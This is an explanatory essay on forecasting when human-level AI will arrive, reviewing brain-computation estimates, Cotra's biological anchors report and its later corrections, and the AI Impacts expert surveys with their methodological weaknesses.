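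He argued that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes. He concluded that the brain's 100 trillion connections must consist mostly of repeated patterns, and that researchers need to understand only those patterns.

The genome argument limits how long a description of the newborn brain can be, but not how long people will take to find that description. Kurzweil partly answered the complexity brake by showing that the software might be compact, but he did not show that it would arrive by 2029.

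Allen and Greaves were also mistaken when they wrote that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Language models have since come a long way without one. Kurzweil was closer when he replied that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, although he still expected brain research to speed up the work. Bostrom had also looked to neuroscience. In 1998 he wrote that backpropagation, a procedure for adjusting a neural network's settings after each error, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of settings.

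### When machines reached these speeds

Bostrom's dates for supercomputers proved accurate. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, above Moravec's estimate and within the predicted window of 2004 to 2008. By 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. This exceeded even Bostrom's unrounded high estimate, within the window he had predicted for that level.

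Affordable machines took longer. Carlsmith's example from 2020 is the V100, a processor widely used for AI, which cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 operations per second, or 10^13 per $1,000. Speed per $1,000 had therefore doubled roughly every 15 months since Moravec's 1999 PC. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations per second in about 2024, before Moravec's date of 2030. It would buy Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 in about 2034, eleven years after his date. The comparison is rough because the V100 figures use its peak speed and the price of the processor without the rest of the computer.

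Blue Gene/L was nowhere near human intelligence. In 2005, Bostrom recorded that it had passed Moravec's figure, but added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. If 10^14 operations per second is enough, only the software was missing from then on, and the method provides no way to calculate how long developing it should take. Moravec allowed almost no time, Kurzweil's dates imply about six years, and Bostrom guessed fifteen, but none of them derived the delay from a measurement.

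But they were right that computing power would matter a great deal. Allen and Greaves correctly objected that running existing software faster would not be enough, but faster computers also help developers produce new software. Carlsmith points out that training in machine learning turns computation and data into programs that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Forecasters can therefore calculate part of the software delay.

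Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil measured the wrong amount of computation. They asked when a computer could run a program as capable as the brain, but developers first have to train the program, which takes far more computation. Carlsmith's report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Cotra's forecast starts from the computation needed for training and uses Carlsmith's brain estimates as one of its inputs.

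## Dates from estimating the computation needed for training

In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Her 169-page report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, is the most detailed argument for a date near 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post about the dispute that followed, notes that the report could influence millions of dollars of funding even though it was an informal draft.

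To make the date something she could calculate, Cotra considered only one of the many ways people might build transformative AI, her term for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. In that scenario, developers train a single very large model and then run many copies of it. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she asked in which year an AI project could get enough computation for that training.

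Computation is easy to count, and it also seemed to be the scarcest resource. Many of the ideas behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. Cotra therefore needed to estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020 and how quickly that amount would become affordable.

### How much computation the training would take

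Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" it. She called the several defensible answers biological anchors, and the largest is ten trillion times the smallest.

The smallest anchor, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, or about a billion seconds. At 10^15 operations per second, the speed Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, this comes to 10^24 operations. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, about 10^28, because things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A very low requirement would also have meant a substantial chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, was already transformative.

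For the largest estimate, Cotra counted the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. She assumed about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The total was about 10^41 operations. Over roughly 600 million years, that is about 5,000 operations per second for each animal.

Cotra put most of her confidence in three anchors between these extremes. For these she assumed that the finished model uses about as much computation as a brain when it runs, and she estimated how much experience a neural network of that size needs:

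training computation = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds of training

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. In reading, that is three or four words. The number of subjective seconds needed for training grows with the size of the model and depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If a model is learning to predict the next word, its prediction can be checked almost at once, but if it is learning to run a company, the results might take years to appear.

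Cotra had no way to measure which horizon transformative work requires, and she considered this the largest uncertainty in the report. She used three ranges:

| Anchor | Effective horizon, in subjective time | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 |

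Even the short-horizon estimate of 10^32 operations allows for a very slow learner. At 10^15 operations per subjective second, that is about three billion years of experience.

The remaining anchor is the human genome, which has about three billion letters. These fit into roughly 750 million bytes, and Cotra supposed that a transformative model might need only that many parameters. As in Kurzweil's argument, the genome is a short set of instructions for growing a brain that learns. Evolution tests a genome over an animal's life, so each "data point" takes years, and Cotra therefore combined the small model with a long horizon. The median estimate was about 10^33 operations.

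She then assigned each answer a probability, based on her judgement rather than any measurement. The lifetime anchor got 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors got 10% each. The three neural-network anchors got 65% together, with 30% on the medium horizon and the rest split almost evenly between the other two. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

The weights, added up from the smallest requirement, reach 50% within the medium-horizon range, at roughly 10^35 operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, had taken about 10^23, or about a trillion times fewer.

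### When developers could afford it

Three trends close the gap in Cotra's model:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest economy. Cotra based this limit on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

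She started the trends in 2025 because she expected an unusually rapid increase in training runs before then and a slowdown afterwards.

The figure for algorithms had the weakest basis. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's explanation of it. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to train image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. A curve fitted to all the networks showed the required computation halving every 16 months.

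Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had worked directly on that image test, but they cannot practise on a transformative model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that of the four main parts of her forecasting model, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about".

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She chose a round number, 2050, as her median to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model's probabilities were somewhat too high in the early years, because regulation or an unforeseen obstacle could delay developers. She thought they were somewhat too low in the later years, because developers would probably have found a route other than enlarging the models of 2020.

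A simplified calculation gives nearly the same date. Suppose a gap of ten factors of ten remains in 2025, which is about 33.2 doublings. If hardware prices and algorithmic requirements each halve every 2.5 years, each contributes 0.4 doublings a year. Spending that doubles every two years contributes 0.5:

33.2 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 26 years

That would be about 2051. But this date ignores limits on spending. If the largest training run cost $1 billion at the start, it would cost about $7 trillion by the end. Spending would reach $300 billion, or 1% of a $30 trillion economy, after about 16 years. From then on, only improvements in hardware and algorithms would help, and the gap would take about 31 years to close.

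### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought the whole approach was a mistake. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues this through an invented dialogue that starts in 1988 with Hans Moravec projecting strong AI for about 2010. Other forecasters follow with their own biological numbers and dates.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the resources a brain uses do not constrain how people will build AI. Nobody would conclude that AI becomes possible once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, and he considered a count of the brain's operations no more informative. How much computation a machine needs depends on how it works, so someone who does not yet know how to build it cannot infer that amount from the brain. Averaging several such counts doesn't help if none of them is relevant to how much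 computation AI needs.

Yudkowsky did think that AGI was coming. He thought people could sometimes foresee an invention but almost never when it would arrive. For example, some had predicted nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1945.

He also had another reason to think 2050 was too late. If enlarging existing models would take until the 2050s, researchers would spend the decades before then looking for something better, and they would probably find it. He offered few dates of his own, and the closest he came was a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

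Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the question, agreed with critics about most of the report's specific weaknesses, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended it as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. If developers could afford to build transformative AI by around the middle of the century just by enlarging the models of 2020, they would probably have it by then, whether they used that method or an easier one. Cotra had not claimed that they would actually build it that way. Epoch AI similarly calls the date a "soft upper bound".

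Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in his dialogue. He argued that the date is an upper bound only if brute force would work with roughly the estimated amount of computation. If people's ignorance of how to build AI raises the requirement by several more factors of ten, even the upper bound is too early. He noted that Cotra's estimate was already about ten trillion times the computation of a single brain, the figure earlier forecasters had relied on.

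Karnofsky's defence is sound, but it implies a best guess earlier than 2050. If a slow and wasteful method would have an even chance of succeeding by then, and better methods might turn up first, the most likely date must be earlier. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't support 2050 either, and neither man was defending it as the most likely date.

Astral Codex Ten argues that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation and steady improvements to the same kind of model, as Cotra assumed. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, but he was right that Cotra's forecast was too late.

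### Where the calculation went wrong

Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040 by 2022. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Better data moved the estimated date further. In 2025 John Crox compared the settings in Davidson's version with measurements and projections from Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten applied most of the results to Cotra's model too. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and hardware prices, but both had left out that developers were letting training runs last longer. With that included, the computation used in the largest runs was growing 3.6-fold a year.

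The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimated that they improve threefold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months instead of every two to three years. Cotra's estimate was probably too low because it relied on the old image test, which had become easy. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and leading AI companies work on hard ones.

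Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and its growth rate is found by multiplying the two kinds of growth. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2020, the model should be as good as one trained with 10^28 operations in 2020. With Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year. When Crox put these figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030.

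The two growth rates being multiplied are not really independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress would therefore disappear if the runs were smaller.

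A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), gives an even higher estimate of algorithmic progress, with the computation needed to reach a given ability falling by a factor of about six each year. Models from different years have usually taken different tests, so the paper places models and tests on a single scale, where a model's expected score on a test depends on how far its ability is above or below the test's difficulty. A model can be placed on this scale even if it has taken only some of the tests. Older and newer models can then be compared by the computation they need to reach the same ability.

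That figure may be too high for Cotra's purpose. Developers can prepare a new model for the kinds of questions in well-known tests, and some questions leak into the training text. Both make a newer model look more efficient than it would be at unfamiliar work. Cotra's original worry, that progress on tests might not carry over to a transformative task, still applies.

Even so, the effect on the date is large. Take the same gap of ten factors of ten, and combine the sixfold gain from algorithms with 3.6-fold growth in computation. Effective compute then grows nearly 22-fold a year:

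10 ÷ log10(6 × 3.6) = 10 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 7.5 years

The gap closes in seven or eight years, instead of the 26 it took at Cotra's rates. Correcting only her rate of algorithmic progress, to Epoch AI's threefold a year, would shorten the wait to about 13 years.

The same arithmetic can date each anchor. Suppose the largest training runs of 2026 use about 10^26 operations, and count the algorithmic gains since 2020 at each rate. Ignoring all of Cotra's limits, effective compute reaches the anchors in these years:

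| Anchor (median operations with 2020 algorithms) | Cotra's rates (2.5-fold a year) | Epoch AI's rates (10.7-fold) | With Ho and colleagues' algorithmic gains (21.6-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime (10^28) | 2029 | before 2026 | before 2026 |
| Short horizon (10^32) | 2039 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Genome (10^33) | 2042 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon (3 × 10^34) | 2046 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Long horizon (10^37) | 2052 | 2034 | 2031 |
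| Evolution (10^41) | 2062 | 2038 | 2034 |

At Cotra's growth rates, the lifetime and evolution anchors give dates 33 years apart, so it matters a great deal which anchor is right. At the fastest rates, even the date from the evolution anchor, which seemed absurdly expensive in 2020, is only eight years away. The growth rates mattered more than the anchors, though critics put much of their effort into the anchors.

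A few critics saw the danger. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He focused on the falling price of hardware but also complained that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, pointed out that Cotra had treated the halving times as fixed numbers. Giving each a range of plausible values would have spread the model's probability more widely. Instead, she gave dates before 2030 only about an 8% chance.

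### The computation behind the models of 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. These included some that had advanced the frontier.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. According to the same discussion, the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

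The disclosure suggests that algorithms contributed even more to AI progress than Epoch AI's growth rates imply. If the largest runs had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020, they would have reached about 2 × 10^26 in 2026. Many Claude models were trained with far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26 operations.

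Even if training runs stopped growing at 10^26 operations, better algorithms alone would bring effective compute to the medium-horizon anchor. This would happen in about 2031 if algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, and in about 2038 if it grew threefold.

Kaplan called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to test ideas, generate training data and run many copies of their models. But Cotra's forecast counts only the operations in one final training run, and that number has become a poor guide to what an AI model can do.

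One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. This stage of training follows pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. The usual measure of pretraining is loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the common scale. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

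### Cotra's latest view

Cotra's model also assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate, but the rate seems to have risen in 2026. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written there with Tom Cunningham, examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The rise in scores on tests of ability sped up much less, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean sevenfold faster progress overall.

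Her most recent statement about dates was *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 6, 2026), which discussed an investigation at Anthropic by her colleagues at METR. They had found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI's contribution to the research was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued.

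Cotra worked out what this implies using effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If software alone makes effective compute grow twice as fast, algorithmic efficiency must be growing more than twice as fast, perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. If better models then speed up the next round of research, the acceleration compounds. She wrote that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year, and that the findings pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

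This came from an extrapolation, and she did not present it as her median. Most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative is also secret, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI. Still, she had made the best-known calculation for 2050, and by then she was discussing dates more than twenty years earlier.

### Which inputs have held up

Measurements since 2020 have disproved Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress and her assumption that it would stay constant. Her figures for hardware prices and spending were much more accurate. Her premise that computation is the main bottleneck is still partly right, since companies are still short of it, but the size of the final training run no longer reflects how they use it.

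The limits she placed on the trends are still untested, because hardware prices have not fallen a millionfold since 2020 and no company has spent 1% of American output on a training run. If the trends slow before they reach the anchors, the later columns of dates will be too early.

The anchors are also mostly untested, because developers would have to build a transformative model to find out how much computation it takes. The lifetime anchor looks too low, because effective compute has passed 10^28 operations by either of the newer estimates of algorithmic progress, and economic growth has not increased tenfold. The lack of such growth is weak evidence against the other anchors, which are at least a thousand times higher than current effective compute by Epoch AI's rates.

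The effective horizon remains as uncertain as Cotra said it was. Astral Codex Ten argues that the shortest version is already ruled out, because models can do most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day, yet they haven't transformed the world. But the effective horizon is the amount of data needed to judge a change during training, not the length of task a model can finish. A model trained on short exercises may turn out to handle long projects, so the short-horizon anchor could still be about right.

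For the calculation to give 2050 again, either effective compute would have to grow much more slowly or the training requirement would have to be much larger. Starting from 10^26 operations in 2026 and using Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress since 2020, effective compute would have to grow 1.7-fold a year to reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2050, compared with the 10.7-fold growth Epoch AI reported. If growth did not slow, the requirement would have to be more than 10^53 operations, about a trillion times the evolution anchor.

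## What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys ask AI researchers when they expect machines to reach human level. Since 2009, the headline answers have ranged from 2040 to the early 2060s, which supports a mid-century date without relying on estimates of the brain's speed or the cost of training.

Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace and colleagues ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019.

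### How the answers become a date

The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022, these were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. About 21% of those invited responded in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

To keep the survey short, the organisers give each respondent only some of the questions. The HLMI date is based on answers from 1,714 of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023.

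Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked for these in two ways. Some respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The others were given 10, 20 and 40 years and estimated the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by then.

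Each person's three answers do not give a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to them. A gamma curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Only two adjustable numbers set its shape, so it often cannot pass through all three answers. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after about 35 years rather than 100. Gamma curves also cannot represent the view that the event may never happen, because they all approach 100% eventually.

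To combine the curves, they took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year.

| Year of survey | Who answered | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at the AGI-09 conference | AI that can pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test) | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
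| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 machine learning researchers | Machines better than the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | HLMI | 2047 |

The 2019 survey set a noticeably easier target than the 2016 one. Machines could fail at almost a tenth of the tasks and had to beat only the median worker, yet the forecast date was just one year earlier. In the forum discussion *2022 AI expert survey results*, a member of Zhang's team explains that people who had also answered in 2016 got the same question again. The new recruits, who got the easier target, gave similar views to the 2016 group, so respondents may not have paid much attention to the details of the definition.

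The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in a single year. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between seems a more likely cause than the extra venues, which Grace and colleagues found made no notable difference to opinion. But forecasts for particular tasks barely changed. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. The forecast for folding laundry, for example, did not come much closer. The contrast with HLMI is partly because most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so their dates had little room to move.

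AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in a fourth round in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives their median date for AI solving a mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem as about 2054. The 2023 respondents had given 2050 for a similar milestone, so forecasts on this question had stopped moving earlier. The 2023 date for HLMI is the one generally used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives it as the researchers' estimate.

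### Tasks and occupations

The survey's largest anomaly is the 69-year gap between its forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation of labour (2116). The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 round and 104 years in the 2022 round.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the two questions to different people. Two random groups of this size (1,714 and 774 people) should hold much the same views, so the 69-year gap between their dates came from something about the questions. Because different people answered each question, the gap does not show that any individual contradicted themselves.

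Grace and colleagues list several candidate explanations, and the other answers help to test some of them.

One possible explanation for the difference is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents asked about full automation may have expected a war or an economic collapse to hold AI back. The 2023 forecasts make this unlikely to be the full explanation. The HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it should be near 30% in 2037, when the curve for full automation reaches only 10%. For disruption to account for the whole difference, respondents would have to put the chance of something derailing AI research within 14 years at about two in three.

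The instruction could matter more now than it did in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If governments did that, HLMI could arrive long after 2047 without the forecast being wrong, at least for respondents who had counted a deliberate halt as a disruption.

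The survey answers do not fit another possible explanation, that people may picture a "task" as desk work and an "occupation" as something that also needs hands. The full-automation group had to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, some of whom work with their hands, came third with 56, ahead of management with 49 and the arts, entertainment and media with 39. If people saw physical work as the main obstacle, plumbers and electricians should have been near the top.

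Some respondents may also have estimated when employers will actually replace all human workers, although the instructions were to consider only what is feasible. Nothing in the published answers rules this out.

The order of the questions is the most convincing candidate explanation. Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of research mathematicians has a hard case in mind when the next question asks about all occupations. The HLMI group didn't answer these questions first and may have imagined a fairly typical task. The blog post *AI Impacts Survey* objects that "every task" is a very high bar, quite different from many or most tasks, and that respondents answering quickly could easily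 miss how high it is.

If this is right, 2047 is closer to a forecast of when machines will do most things better than people, and the researchers would have given a later date if they had applied the definition of HLMI. But 2116 isn't necessarily the better forecast, because focusing on the hardest job helps only if people can tell which job that is. Their most common answer was computer and mathematical work, in which AI has since advanced very quickly.

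### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two ways of asking about HLMI should also give the same date. A researcher who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 17 years should give a probability a little above 50% for 20 years.

Respondents who filled in years gave a combined forecast that reached a 50% chance in 2040, 17 years away, compared with 2057, 34 years away, for those who filled in probabilities. Earlier rounds had the same bias towards later dates whenever the organisers fixed the years and asked for probabilities.

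One plausible reason is that asking for the year by which the event has a 90% chance of happening assumes there is such a year, which may make the event seem inevitable. Respondents who are given years and asked for probabilities can express doubt by writing 5%, 10% and 20%. Another is that respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years on the form might take 40 years to be a reasonable time to wait.

Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. That is sensible, but the 2047 date depends on it. If they had used only one form of the question, the survey's best-known result would have been either 2040 or 2057. Even 2057 would have been a real change from the previous year's combined forecast of 2060.

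The survey's 50% date for full automation is 2116, which is 93 years away, but most of its fixed-year questions stopped at 50 years. Nobody who answered in that form gave a probability for a date so remote, so their contribution to the 2116 date comes from extending a gamma curve beyond their last answer. A different curve could fit their answers equally well and reach 50% decades earlier or later.

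### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers to see how much the date depends on the method of analysis. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* he recommends four changes and rates how much each matters and how sure he is that it is an improvement.

The choice of curve mattered least. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curve with more flexible ones that can fit a person's three answers more closely. He is highly confident that this is better, but it barely changed the combined forecast because the gamma curve's misfits for individual respondents largely disappear in the average.

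How to combine the curves matters much more. The group's probability for each year can be the mean of the individual probabilities or the median, which is the middle respondent's probability. For example, three researchers might each think that the event has a constant chance of happening in any given year, with 50% dates 5, 40 and 50 years away. The median probability reaches 50% after 40 years. The mean reaches it 19 years earlier, after 21 years, because the first researcher's probability is by then about 95%, while the others' are about 30% and 25%.

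A very late forecast can instead push back the date when the mean probability reaches 50%. If the three dates are 10, 20 and 200 years away, the middle one is 20 years away, but the mean probability takes between 25 and 26 years to reach 50%.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and there are good arguments for both the mean and the median. If one of the three researchers is right and nobody can tell which, each has a one in three chance of being right, so the mean of their answers is the correct probability. The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, which hurts if the researchers who gave them know something but helps if they misread the question or typed a careless number.

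The choice also affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom reported the middle respondent's own 50% year, which is the year when the median curve reaches 50%. The dates from 2016 onwards in the table above come from averaged curves, so some of the difference between the 2012–13 poll and the later ones could be due to how the answers were combined.

Adamczewski's third change is to treat HLMI and full automation as two ways of asking about one event and to combine the answers. He is moderately confident in this. The effect on the 2050 date is easy to estimate. By 2050 the HLMI curve is slightly above 50%. If the full-automation curve rises steadily from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, it is at about 17%. With equal weight on each:

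(52% + 17%) ÷ 2 ≈ 35%

On this reading, AI researchers in 2023 thought there was about a one in three chance that machines would surpass people at all work by 2050. That is well below the even odds implied by the HLMI date, which is based on the same respondents' answers.

The change he is surest of is to show the range of individual answers along with the average. Respondents' curves differ enormously, and many respondents don't seem to know it. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". A headline such as "AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047" encourages the same mistake, because it presents the middle of a wide spread as a common opinion.

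### Who answers

The early polls drew heavily on people who had chosen to work on human-level AI. All 21 respondents in 2009 were attending a conference on AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to go to one. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised this objection to the 2012–13 poll as well. The results for its four groups show that he had a point:

| Group | Answered | Invited | Median 50% date |
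|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 88 | 2048 |
| Participants at AGI conferences | 72 | 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 100 | 2050 |

The AGI group gave the earliest date and was the most likely to respond. It supplied 42% of the responses, and its median of 2040 was also the median for all respondents. Without these enthusiasts, the overall median would have been about 2050. Their answers therefore made the poll's date roughly ten years earlier, but the most cited researchers also gave a mid-century date.

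Walsh's own survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), suggests a larger effect. He polled about 300 people who had published at mainstream AI and robotics conferences and, much as Müller and Bostrom had, asked when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical human. The experts' median dates for a 50% chance of this were in the 2060s. He also asked more than 500 non-experts, most of them readers of an article about AI. Their median was around 2040, about two decades earlier than the experts' and in line with the AGI enthusiasts'.

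The later surveys avoid this problem by inviting everyone who published at the chosen venues, but not everyone responds. Researchers who find advanced AI exciting or frightening may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, since it could over-represent people optimistic about what the field can achieve. In the discussion of the 2022 round, one reader noticed that the survey prominently displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, and asked whether this had affected who took part. The reply was that there were probably no data on selection bias and no obvious way to measure it.

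For the 2023 round, the organisers compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most groups answered at similar rates. This makes bias less likely in characteristics that organisers can look up, such as where someone works. The comparison cannot show whether people who expect HLMI soon were more willing to answer, because nobody knows what the non-respondents expect.

The missing 85% could make a large difference. Suppose the people who did not answer would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047, compared with 50% among those who did:

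0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%

If the non-respondents expected HLMI later than the respondents did, the field as a whole would think HLMI by 2047 less likely than not. They could equally have expected it earlier. Having nearly four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022 let Grace and colleagues estimate the average more precisely, but it did not remove this uncertainty, because the average still covered only those who chose to reply.

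Even among those who reply, forecasts vary with background. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The gap was wider in 2016, when Asian respondents expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. These researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so one group is unlikely to have had better evidence. The combined date therefore depends partly on how many people from each region publish at the chosen venues in a given year.

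### Whether building AI gives skill at dating it

One reason to survey AI researchers is that they know which methods are improving and which problems no method has solved, while an outsider reading the news may not be able to tell a real advance from a good demonstration. Grace and colleagues think that familiarity with AI puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses. But they add that respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the economic and political influences on progress.

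People usually become good at forecasting by making many predictions and soon finding out which were wrong, as weather forecasters do every day. The median respondent in the 2023 survey had worked in their area of AI for five years and was predicting an event that the group placed 24 years away. Hardly any respondents could have made a forecast that far ahead before and seen how it turned out.

Wording effects are also evidence against such skill. The researchers' date for HLMI was twice as far away under one form of the question as under the other. An engineer who understands a bridge will give about the same load limit whether asked how many tonnes it can carry or how likely it is to hold 40 tonnes. People with a settled estimate would not change their answer so much with the wording, so many respondents were probably working out an answer for the first time as they filled in the form.

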